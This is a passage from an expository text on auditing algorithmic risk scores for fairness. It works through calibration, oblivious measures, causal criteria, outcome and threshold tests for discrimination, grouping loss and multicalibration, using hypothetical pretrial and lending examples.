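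This looser test gives the maker no more power over a single court. Tang and colleagues prove that any decision-calibrated predictor can be turned into a fully calibrated one that is worth the same to the maker. In the pretrial case, the maker would replace each detained person's score with the average score of everyone detained, and do the same for those released. Each average falls on the same side of the threshold as the scores it replaces, so no decision changes, and the limits are still 0 and 400. They also show that the maker needn't know the full distribution of true risks. Their algorithm learns a nearly optimal predictor from past cases, and the number of cases it needs does not grow with the number of possible combinations of features.

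A court might skip formal tests and learn from experience which decisions work well after each score. Jain and Perchet show that this can protect it less than a calibration test would. In their example, a receiver favours whichever action has the best cumulative record for a given forecast. The forecaster uses two labels honestly for the first half of the period, then swaps their meanings. The cumulative record changes slowly, so the receiver keeps choosing actions that suit the old meanings. The forecaster's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

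### Calibration without any knowledge

So far the maker has known the true risks, but calibration doesn't require any knowledge of them. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather. The randomness is needed because a forecaster who may not randomise can always lose. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is on the wrong side.

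*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that one randomised forecasting strategy is calibrated against every strategy an imaginary rainmaker could use. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could easily be calibrated by announcing the chance of rain it implied. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees a randomised strategy that works without this knowledge. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the calibration error to 1/N, so a thousand days suffice for an error of ten percentage points, and a million for one point.

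This forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. The maker of a risk score usually has to fix the scores before any outcomes arrive, and so needs to know slightly more, namely the group's base rate. Giving everyone that rate as their score is then enough to pass a calibration test. In either setting, passing the test is no evidence that the maker understood anything about individuals.

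An official's knowledge affects which distortions are possible. An official who knew only that 20% of white defendants reoffend could still have all 1,000 released by scoring everyone at 20%, but couldn't have 400 of them detained, because that requires finding the 200 people with a 40% risk. Jain and Perchet find the same difference in their model. When the weather follows an unknown but stable pattern (an ergodic Markov chain), an ignorant forecaster can guarantee roughly the payoff of always announcing the average, while an informed one can choose among all the contractions.

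### What outcome data can rule out

Outcome data can reveal that a risk score is miscalibrated or less informative than it appears. The standard tool is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. As Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating*, it is the sum of two parts, B = K + R. The calibration part K is the average squared gap between each person's risk score and the outcome rate among people who share that score. The refinement part R is the average of f(1 − f), where f is that outcome rate. R is smaller when the risk score better separates people who have the outcome from those who don't.

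Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% has K = 0 and R = 0, while one who always says 50% also has K = 0 but has R = 0.25. An auditor with only the forecasts and the weather can easily tell which forecaster is more informative.

K is 0 for both groups of the official's defendants, but R is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for white defendants and 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.148 for Black defendants. The official might try to remove this difference in R by randomly assigning white defendants scores of 10%, 20% and 40% in the same proportions as for Black defendants. But white defendants would reoffend at a rate of 20% whatever their score, so R would still be 0.16. K would rise from zero to 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.012, and an auditor would see at once that the scores were wrong.

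A calibrated score can't be more spread out than the true risks, so its spread shows the least that somebody could have predicted from the features. If some people in a group have a calibrated score of 40% and others 10%, the features distinguish between them. Outcome data therefore give a lower bound on how much the features can predict, but no upper bound short of perfect prediction. A distorted score is one that predicts less than the features would have allowed.

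The ranking of two calibrated scores can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) give an example in which one of two calibrated forecasts has better refinement under squared error but worse refinement under another, equally legitimate scoring rule. The ranking is the same under all such rules if one score is a refinement of the other in the sense used by Garg and colleagues.

### Small samples

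The impossibility proof assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly. With data on a limited number of people, even miscalibration can go undetected. Suppose the maker uses an error allowance of two percentage points to detain 600 of the 1,000 defendants. The court sees a score of 30% for each of them, which implies 180 reoffenders, but the true expected number is 160. A conventional test at the 5% level rejects the score only if 157 or fewer reoffend, which happens about 40% of the time. With an allowance of one point and 500 people detained, the test detects the error only about one time in seven.

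Accurate scores can also fail tests by chance. Jain and Perchet point out that after one day, a truthful forecast of an 80% chance of rain will look badly wrong whether it rains or not, so they reduce the permitted error only gradually as data accumulate. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who separately tests ten score levels in two groups, each at the 5% significance level, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure in a perfectly accurate score.

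Auditors often group nearby scores into bins so that each bin has enough people, but this can hide the evidence they need. Gopalan and Hu consider a population in which half the people always have the outcome and half never do. If everyone's score is 50%, the calibration error is zero. Moving each score by just 0.1 points, to 49.9% for those who never have the outcome and 50.1% for those who always do, raises the error to 49.9 points. The measured error can be zero or nearly 50 points, depending on whether the auditor uses an odd or even number of bins.

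The difference between 49.9% and 50.1% would help an auditor detect distortion, because it would show that the maker could tell the two kinds of people apart. A maker who pools people carelessly may leave such differences in the decimals, so unrounded scores are worth requesting. Rounding the scores or publishing only categories removes this evidence.

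## What does the critique of oblivious measures prove?

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a measure as oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and score. Calibration checks, error rates and AUC are all oblivious, so they are calculated without information about the features, the formula or how the maker arrived at it.

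Hardt and colleagues propose their own oblivious measure, equalized odds, which is another name for separation (the score is independent of group among people with the same outcome). They wanted to improve on demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to get a favourable decision. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. If the groups default at different rates, demographic parity also rules out perfect predictions, which equalized odds allows. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that no oblivious measure, including theirs, can distinguish between a pair of scores that most people would judge very differently.

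### Two lenders

The two scores can be thought of as the work of two lenders who both want to predict repayment, so a high score is good for the applicant. The paper codes the outcome Y as 1 for repayment and −1 for default, and the group A as 1 or −1, which keeps the formulas short.

The first lender has two features. X₁ reveals an applicant's group but is otherwise no help in predicting repayment; the paper's examples are the languages spoken at home and a great-great-grandfather's profession. X₂ is a record of past financial activity. Reliable payers have better records, and the record is related to group only because reliable payers are more common in one group. (Y has to stand for a lasting trait that shows first in the record and then in the repayment, since a later repayment can't cause an earlier record.) This lender's most accurate score uses both group membership and the record,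 so two applicants with identical records get different scores if they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues compare this to profiling.

The second lender has one feature, income (X₃). Average income differs between the groups, but the chance of repayment depends on income alone. The most accurate score is income itself, so applicants with the same income get the same score whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues don't regard this score as directly discriminatory.

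### Why their data can be identical

Half of each lender's applicants belong to each group. For the first lender, the paper assumes:

- P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)), so 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay.
- X₂ = Y + N(0, 1), which is the outcome plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The score is R* = A + X₂.

For the second lender, it assumes:

- In group a, income X₃ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and otherwise a − 1.
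- P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2xy)) in both groups.
- The score is R* = X₃.

The joint distribution of group, score and outcome is the product P(A) × P(R* | A) × P(Y | R*, A), so the lenders' data are identical if all three factors match. P(A) is one half for both lenders.

The second factor is the distribution of scores within a group. The first lender's scores are a + Y + noise. The 88% of group 1 who repay have scores centred on 2, and the 12% who default have scores centred on 0. The 12% of group −1 who repay have scores centred on 0, and the 88% who default have scores centred on −2. The rule for the second lender's incomes produces the same mixtures.

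The third factor is the chance of repayment at each score, which for the first lender follows from Bayes' rule. Before looking at the record, the odds that a member of group a will repay are P(Y = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = −1 | A = a) = exp(2a). A record of x multiplies those odds by the ratio of its likelihood among people who repay to its likelihood among people who default:

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

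The odds become exp(2a) × exp(2x) = exp(2(a + x)). Since a + x is the score, which can be called s, the odds are exp(2s), and therefore

P(Y = y | R* = s, A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2sy)).

The right-hand side no longer includes group and is the same rule that links repayment to income for the second lender, so the third factor matches too.

A score of 0.5 can serve as a check. A member of group 1 with this score has a record of −0.5, so the odds of repayment are e² × e⁻¹ = e. A member of group −1 with this score has a record of 1.5, so the odds are e⁻² × e³ = e. Odds of e to 1 are a probability of 73%. For the second lender, an income of 0.5 gives the same probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

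The paper also works out the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. For both lenders, it is R* − A. The first lender would use the record and ignore group. The second would subtract 1 from the income of everyone in group 1 and add 1 to the income of everyone in group −1, which the paper calls "corrective discrimination". Because both lenders make the same subtraction, these scores can't distinguish between them either.

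Any oblivious test must therefore give both lenders the same result. R* has an AUC of 0.92 in each group, and people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. But R* fails equalized odds. If each lender approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying, it approves 98% of the people in group 1 who would repay and only 50% of those in group −1. The adjusted score R* − A satisfies equalized odds but fails calibration, because among people with an adjusted score of 0.5, 95% of those in group 1 repay and only 27% of those in group −1 do. An auditor who insists on equalized odds will therefore reject the lender who looks only at income, and one who is satisfied with calibration will accept the lender who uses group membership.

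### Why seeing the features may not help

Suppose both lenders also hand over a table with all three features. Hardt and colleagues point out that these tables can also be identical, with X₁ equal to A and X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂ in both. Income happens to equal group plus record for the first lender, and record to equal income minus group for the second. We therefore can't distinguish the lenders using any statistic computed from the tables.

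An auditor would have to know what the columns mean and what causes what. If somebody raised the incomes of randomly chosen applicants, more of them would repay in the second lender's world but not in the first's. Hardt and colleagues proposed an oblivious measure, despite its limits, because they wanted to avoid relying on such assumptions.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) instead makes the assumptions explicit using causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. One example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women's rate was slightly higher. Someone who accepts department choice as a legitimate explanation is treating it as a resolving variable, one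 that group membership affects in a way they consider non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if group membership affects it along any path of arrows that does not pass through a resolving variable.

This definition distinguishes the two lenders if income is a resolving variable. The second lender's score then shows no unresolved discrimination, because group affects it only through income. The first lender's score does show unresolved discrimination, because group enters the formula directly.

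Kilbertus and colleagues then use the two lenders' scenarios to prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. An observational criterion can use the features as well as the score, group and outcome, so the theorem covers more than oblivious measures. It holds even if everyone has agreed which variables are resolving.

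### The objection about faithfulness

The theorem depends on a coincidence in how the first lender's score weights group. Group affects repayment directly in that lender's case, so group and repayment are independent among people with the same score only because the score gives group exactly the right weight. They are also independent for the second lender, but there the reason is that group affects repayment only through income. If the first lender's score were 1.2A + X₂, then among people with a score of 0.5, 65% of group 1 and 80% of group −1 would repay, and an auditor could see the difference.

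Researchers who infer causes from data often assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Under that assumption, the two lenders could not have produced the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues concede this but argue that faithfulness naturally fails when people design predictors.

The reply is convincing for scores. A maker who fits the most accurate score looks for the weight at which group adds no further information about repayment. An auditor who assumed faithfulness would see that group and repayment are independent at each score, and would conclude that group affects repayment only through what the score measures. That conclusion is false for the first lender, where the independence results from the maker's ordinary search for accuracy.

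The objection is stronger when the auditor has raw features. A real income column would rarely equal the sum of a group code and a payment record, so the features could help rule out one of the graphs. They might still not identify the correct graph, because even with faithfulness, the independences in the data only narrow the candidates to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that may differ in the direction of some arrows.

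An auditor who uses a causal definition also has to supply the causal graph, and a wrong graph can produce a wrong verdict. Kilbertus (2021) returns to the theorem in a doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. The thesis also develops tools to measure how unfair a supposedly fair model could be if unrecorded factors affected several of its variables.

### How the two lenders differ from the official

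Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that their observation about the official who hid white defendants' risks resembles one by Hardt and colleagues, but the two results concern different problems. Both lenders' scores are as accurate as the features allow, because the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)) converts them into each applicant's true probability of repaying. People may still object to the role that group plays in the first lender's score. The official's score, by contrast, is wrong for 600 white defendants because the official ignored their records.

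| | The two lenders | The official and the analyst with missing records |
|---|---|---|
| What is identical | Score, group and outcome, and possibly the features | Score, group and outcome |
| Is the score as accurate as the features allow? | Yes, for both lenders | Only for the analyst |
| What differs | What causes repayment, and how group enters the score | Whether the maker ignored recorded information |
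| What would tell them apart | Knowing what the features mean and what causes what | Comparing the scores with the recorded features |

An auditor who compared each person's score with their true risk would therefore catch the official but find nothing wrong with either lender. The critique by Hardt and colleagues gives no reason to think that a particular score is inaccurate.

### Why accurate scores have unequal error rates

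Both lenders fail equalized odds even though their scores are accurate, and a similar pattern appears in the Broward County data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a single threshold there that would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. These gaps arose because a larger share of Black defendants had a high estimated risk, which was partly due to their being more likely to have prior arrests.

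Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal defendant's risk is right at the threshold, and comparing marginal defendants from two groups would show whether both groups face the same standard. The false positive rate is an average that also includes people far from the threshold, so it depends on both the threshold and how risk is distributed in each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a hypothetical in which prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people, and courts release all the new defendants because their risk of violence is low. In the earlier pretrial example, the court detained 120 of the 800 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 15%. If the new policy added 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, the rate would fall to 120 out of 1,200, or 10%, even though the same 120 people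 would still be in jail and another 400 would have been arrested.

Unequal error rates might also arise because the features predict less well for one group. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives makers of scores a reason to fix this, because a lender that has to satisfy it can't predict any group more accurately than the group it predicts worst. To make better decisions, the lender would have to collect better features for that group.

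Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence that a score uses worse information about one group. In their Broward model, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the features predicted about equally well for both. The base rates differed, as 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were newly arrested for violent offences. In their blurring experiment, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, so a maker could close the gap by making the score worse.

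That experiment is stronger evidence against equal false positive rates than against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. The blurred score has an AUC of 0.57 for one group and 0.75 for the other, so its true positive rates would almost certainly differ.

A court could also equalise false positive rates without damaging the scores, by using a different detention threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful pair would be 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same risk.

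### Outcome tests of lenders and police

Researchers encountered infra-marginality long before they audited algorithms. The simplest test for discrimination by human decision-makers, the benchmark test, compares how often they decide in favour of each group. But if a bank approves fewer minority applicants, the groups may differ in creditworthiness in ways the researcher can't observe. The economist Gary Becker therefore proposed looking at the results of the decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants. Researchers later applied this outcome test to the police. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

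Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show how the outcome test can fail in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers know each driver's chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, although officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

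The paper also constructs two situations that produce identical data. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first situation, the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so red drivers face the lower standard of evidence. In the second, it is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers face the lower standard. The second situation is possible because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out. The paper calls it quite ordinary. For example, innocent members of a minority may be nervous because they expect discrimination, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty people.

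Simoiu and colleagues proposed a threshold test, which estimates the distribution of risk and the search threshold together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

In Raleigh, the threshold test contradicted the outcome test. Officers there found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The paper suggests that more Black drivers had contraband in plain view, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer's report of seeing contraband. Those searches usually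 succeed, so they would raise the average success rate for Black drivers.

The threshold test has to assume that the risk distributions have a particular shape and that race and department affect them in a simple, separable way. Gaebler and Goel (2024) object in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the test's results are sensitive to the form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. They suggest combining the two older tests and concluding that a lender discriminates against a group only if members of that group get fewer loans and repay them more often.

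This works if the proportion of minority applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases. This condition is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property, a standard assumption in economics. Suppose a lender holds minority applicants to the same threshold as everyone else, or a lower one. If minority applicants are the more creditworthy group, they will get loans at least as often, so the benchmark test can't indicate discrimination against them. If they are the less creditworthy group, minority borrowers will repay no more often than other borrowers, so the outcome test can't indicate discrimination. At least one of the tests must therefore be right, which means both are right when they agree.

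Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. The test indicated that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) adapts the approach to study how conferences decide on papers with similar review scores.

The combined test can fail when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. In one of the paper's examples, a lender applies the same 50% threshold to everyone. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group. Gaebler and Goel add that if the assumption fails, one might wonder whether decision-makers are ignoring important features to hide their intentions, as lenders did with redlining.

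These tests are of limited help with distorted risk scores because they are designed to detect unequal thresholds. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, the thresholds an algorithm applies can be observed directly. The official openly applied a 30% threshold to everyone and distorted the scores instead. The combined test can't even be run on the official's decisions, because the court detained no white defendants, so there is no reoffending rate to compare.

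The combined test could be applied to the official who wanted to harm white defendants and gave 400 of them a score of 30%. The court would detain 40% of white defendants, of whom 30% would reoffend, and 20% of Black defendants, of whom 40% would. Both parts of the test would indicate that white defendants face a lower threshold. But the results would be the same in a county where 30% was the best estimate anyone could make for those 400 people, because the test is itself an oblivious measure.

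### A reason to investigate further

Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying equalized odds does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They intend the criterion as a way to find and measure possible problems that need further scrutiny. They think resolving these problems requires investigating the field in question.

The case study in "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify for those rates than white or Asian people. The scores also predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. Different default rates between groups and less predictive data for some groups could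 both contribute to the gap in who qualified, even if nobody distorted the scores.

The gap does give an investigator a starting point. The paper mentions that the scoring formula uses features such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps, which may vary with culture, and so with race, in ways that make the score unfair. An investigator could check whether the number of accounts predicts default equally well in each group, but would need each person's features.

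## What do the input data add?

The official who gave all 1,000 white defendants a score of 20% and the analyst with missing records produce the same outcome data. An auditor who also has each defendant's features can tell them apart by taking people from one group who have the same score and checking whether any recorded feature still predicts who reoffends. If the score equals the true risk r(x), no feature will, because everyone with that score has the same risk. If a feature does predict reoffending, the score has left out information that was on file.

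### Looking within one score

Suppose the official's file records whether each defendant has few, some or many prior arrests. For the white defendants, it shows this:

| Prior arrests | White defendants | Score | Reoffend | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 400 | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Some | 400 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| Many | 200 | 20% | 80 | 40% |

The auditor can see this with little data. A random sample of 100 white defendants would include about 40 with few prior arrests and 20 with many. The expected gap between the two groups' reoffending rates is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or about 12 points. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect this gap about 70% of the time. With all 1,000 defendants, the standard error falls below 4 points, so chance could not plausibly explain a 30-point gap.

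In the county with missing records, the prior-arrests column is blank for every white defendant, so the auditor cannot split them by prior arrests. Under the other innocent explanation, white defendants have full records that happen not to predict reoffending, and all three rows would show a rate of about 20%. The input data therefore distinguish three situations that look identical in the outcome data.

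Comparing defendants with matching records is a more direct check. In the same file, a Black defendant with many prior arrests scores 40%, and a white defendant with the same record scores 20%. The difference shows that group membership affected the score, but not which score is wrong, since the same record could predict different rates of reoffending in different groups. In the outcome data, people with many prior arrests reoffend at a rate of 40% in both groups, so the white defendant's score is too low.

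### Measuring the lost information

A natural measure of the loss is the mean squared gap between true risk and score. Garg and colleagues multiply this by four and get 0.048 for the white defendants, so the mean squared gap is 0.012. For the Black defendants it is 0.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show how this loss fits into the Brier score, which is the sum of three parts:

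E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

Here C is the outcome rate among people with a given score, and Q is the true risk r(x). The first part is the calibration error, the second is the information lost between the features and the score, and the third is the uncertainty that remains even with every feature. The sum is 0 + 0.012 + 0.148 = 0.160 for the official's white defendants and 0 + 0 + 0.160 = 0.160 for the analyst's. From outcome data, the auditor can compute only the total of the last two parts, and needs the features to separate them.

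The official's scheme changed the court's decision for every high-risk white defendant, but it had little effect on overall accuracy. Ignoring the white defendants' records raises their Brier score from 0.148 to 0.160, which means their scores typically differ from their true risk by 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012). The Brier score for all 2,000 defendants rises only from 0.148 to 0.154, or about 4%. Most of that total comes from uncertainty about individuals that no score could remove. An auditor who compared only overall accuracy might dismiss the difference.

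Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibrating with only the existing score can reduce the calibration error but not the information loss. The 1,000 white defendants would get a new score, but they would all still share it.

### Estimating the loss from real records

Real files don't include people's true risks, so an auditor has to estimate the loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed a method for this in *Beyond calibration*. They call the loss "grouping loss" because it comes from grouping people with different risks under one score. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, although some of them certainly have cancer and others have a risk of only 20%.

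The method divides the people at each score into regions according to their features and compares the outcome rates. If people with a score of 70% split evenly between two regions with outcome rates of 60% and 80%, the loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate is a lower bound because people within a region can also differ in risk, so a result of zero might only mean that the auditor divided people by the wrong features.

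Chance also creates differences between small regions. Suppose all white defendants had a risk of 20%, and an auditor sampled 100 of them and divided them into three groups by prior arrests. The observed rates would still differ slightly, and the apparent loss would average about 0.003, a quarter of the official's true figure. With 1,000 defendants, it would be a tenth as large. An uncorrected estimate would therefore make scores look worse for a small minority than for a large majority, even if the scores were accurate for both. Petersen and colleagues warn of a similar problem with estimates of calibration error, which also depend on sample size.

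Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the part of the apparent loss that they expect from chance. If n people have the same score, with an outcome rate of c, and region j contains nⱼ of them with an outcome rate of μⱼ, the corrected estimate for that score is

Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(μⱼ − c)² − [Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) μⱼ(1 − μⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1)].

They choose the regions with a decision tree, a model that splits people repeatedly by whichever feature best separates the outcomes. They fit the tree on one half of the data and measure the outcome rates on the other half, so that they don't mistake patterns that exist only in the sample for real ones. They also correct for binning, because if the auditor puts people with scores of 20% and 25% in one bin, some of the variation in the bin comes from differences that the original score had captured.

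Ordinary models also lose information. The paper tested 15 existing image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. Most had a substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration, but they had little or none on standard photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic had a detectable loss on five topics absent from its training data, but not on the five it had trained on. A score developed in one place and used in another could plausibly lose information in the same way. Northpointe had not trained COMPAS specifically for Broward County, so a loss there would not by itself suggest deliberate distortion.

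The estimator needs only scores, features and outcomes, so researchers can apply it to systems they didn't build. For example, *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses it to study confidence scores for language models' answers.

### When the loss changes decisions

The mean squared gap doesn't show whether anyone received the wrong decision. Suppose two thirds of the white defendants had a true risk just under 30% and the rest had no risk at all. Their average risk would still be about 20%, and the mean squared gap would be about 0.02, larger than the official's 0.012. But nobody's true risk would exceed the 30% threshold, so releasing everyone would be correct.

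Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out the least and the most harm that a given loss can do. For people who share a calibrated score c, with a threshold t and a mean squared gap G, the expected cost per person is at most

½ × [√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|].

This formula measures the loss in prevented crimes, using the earlier rule that detaining someone with risk r has a net benefit of r − t. For the white defendants, c = 0.2, t = 0.3 and G = 0.012, so the loss is at most 0.024 per person, or 24 prevented crimes per 1,000 defendants. The actual loss was 20 per 1,000. The minimum is zero, because we could be sure that some decisions were wrong only if G exceeded c(t − c) = 0.02.

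Both limits rise as the score approaches the threshold. If the score is at the threshold, any lost information leads to some wrong decisions. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with scores near the threshold and look at the subgroups' outcome rates as well as the average loss. In this example, the 40% rate among people with many prior arrests is more informative than the average loss of 0.012.

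The paper tested its estimates on six language models that detect hate speech, using 14 datasets. The estimated harm to decisions from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much decisions improved with further training, beyond the improvement from recalibration. Calibration error, Brier score and AUC each explained at most a tenth. This supports the view that summary measures of accuracy are a poor guide to harmful losses of information, at least for those models.

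### Why each group needs its own test

An auditor who tests all groups together can miss a loss that affects only one of them. Suppose a feature separates people by 30 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the data, and makes no difference in the other groups. If the feature is equally common in every group, the gap in the combined data will be only 3 points. If a feature raises risk in one group and lowers it in another, the gap may disappear. Testing the groups separately also shows whose information is missing. The auditor needs to know this to tell a generally weak score from one that is weak only for white defendants.

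A feature can mean different things in different groups because of how officials record it. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that minorities who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. In a hypothetical population of 500 Black and 500 white defendants, 200 in each group have sold drugs. Sellers have a 40% risk of violent reoffending, compared with 10% for everyone else. Police have arrested 160 of the Black sellers but only 80 of the white ones, and have made no drug arrests among people who didn't sell. Among people without a drug arrest, the risk is then 14% for Black defendants and 19% for white defendants, because more of the white ones are sellers whom the police never caught. A model that ignores race would give everyone without a drug arrest a risk of 16%.

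Corbett-Davies and Goel note that if the outcome is accurate, the maker can easily correct this by including group membership in the model or fitting a separate model for each group. The obstacle is often legal. A strict rule they call anti-classification forbids any decision that depends on protected attributes such as race or sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that including race as an input raises legal and policy complications, which is one reason makers drop features that predict differently across groups.

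American law treats sex somewhat differently. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing court to use a risk assessment that took sex into account, reasoning that including sex made the assessment more accurate. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the challenge rested on due process, and the court did not decide whether using sex violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

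These rules affect what an auditor should compare the score with. In the drug example, 16% is the best score a maker could give people without a drug arrest while ignoring race. The remaining gaps of two or three points result from the rule, so counting them as distortion would be unfair. The auditor can estimate true risk twice, once with group membership among the features and once without it, and hold the maker responsible only for the information the law allowed it to use. Even when the score has to ignore race, the auditor can still use race to sort people for the test, because the test isn't used to make decisions about defendants.

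The official violated anti-classification, the rule against using race in a score, by using the arrest records of Black defendants and ignoring those of white defendants. A score that ignored race would have treated the same arrest record the same way for everyone. The bank that scored by zip code complied with anti-classification but still did harm. The auditor can detect its scheme by dividing Northside's applicants by credit history, which reveals default rates of 5% and 35% in groups that all received a score of 20%.

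### Multicalibration

Real files have many features, and a loss may appear only when an auditor combines several of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard that covers such combinations. It applies to a chosen collection of subgroups, such as all those defined by up to four conditions. One subgroup might be people who are under 25, employed and without a prior conviction. A score is multicalibrated if, in every subgroup in the collection, people with a score of v have an average true risk within a small margin α of v. The subgroups can overlap, and the definition makes allowances for very small ones.

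One of their motivating examples resembles the official's scheme but involves no hostility. A lender develops its algorithm mainly to predict repayment outside a disadvantaged community, where there is more profit to gain, and the algorithm gives everyone in the community the same low chance of repaying. The score is calibrated for the community, but creditworthy people there can't get loans. If those people form one of the subgroups in the collection, the score fails multicalibration.

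The paper also gives an algorithm for repairing a score. It searches for a subgroup and a score level at which the average outcome is too far from the score, corrects those people's scores, and repeats until it finds no more such groups. For the white defendants, it might first find the 200 people with many prior arrests and move them from 20% to 40%, which reduces the mean squared gap by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Moving the 400 people with few prior arrests to 10% removes the other 0.004. The algorithm must stop eventually because each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks by at least a minimum amount.

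An auditor can run the search without making any corrections. Each violation it finds is specific, for example that white defendants with many prior arrests score 20% but reoffend at a rate of 40%. The search would also expose the more careful official who gave only 400 white defendants a pooled score of 25%, since their prior arrests separate those with a 10% risk from those with a 40% risk. The maker can't easily object that a repair would ruin the score, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that repairs hardly reduce accuracy and that large corrections improve it.

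The standard protects only the subgroups in the collection, and searching a large collection can be slow. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that achieving multicalibration is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for checking a finished predictor against a broad family of calibration tests. In the worst case, a score could have systematic errors that no practical search would find. This matters less if the lost information is about something as simple as prior arrests.

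Multicalibration also does not test whether it was right to use a feature. It depends only on scores, outcomes and features, so the criticism by Kilbertus and colleagues applies to it, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Both lenders described by Hardt and colleagues would satisfy multicalibration, since their scores are as accurate as their features allow.

### How much data the search needs

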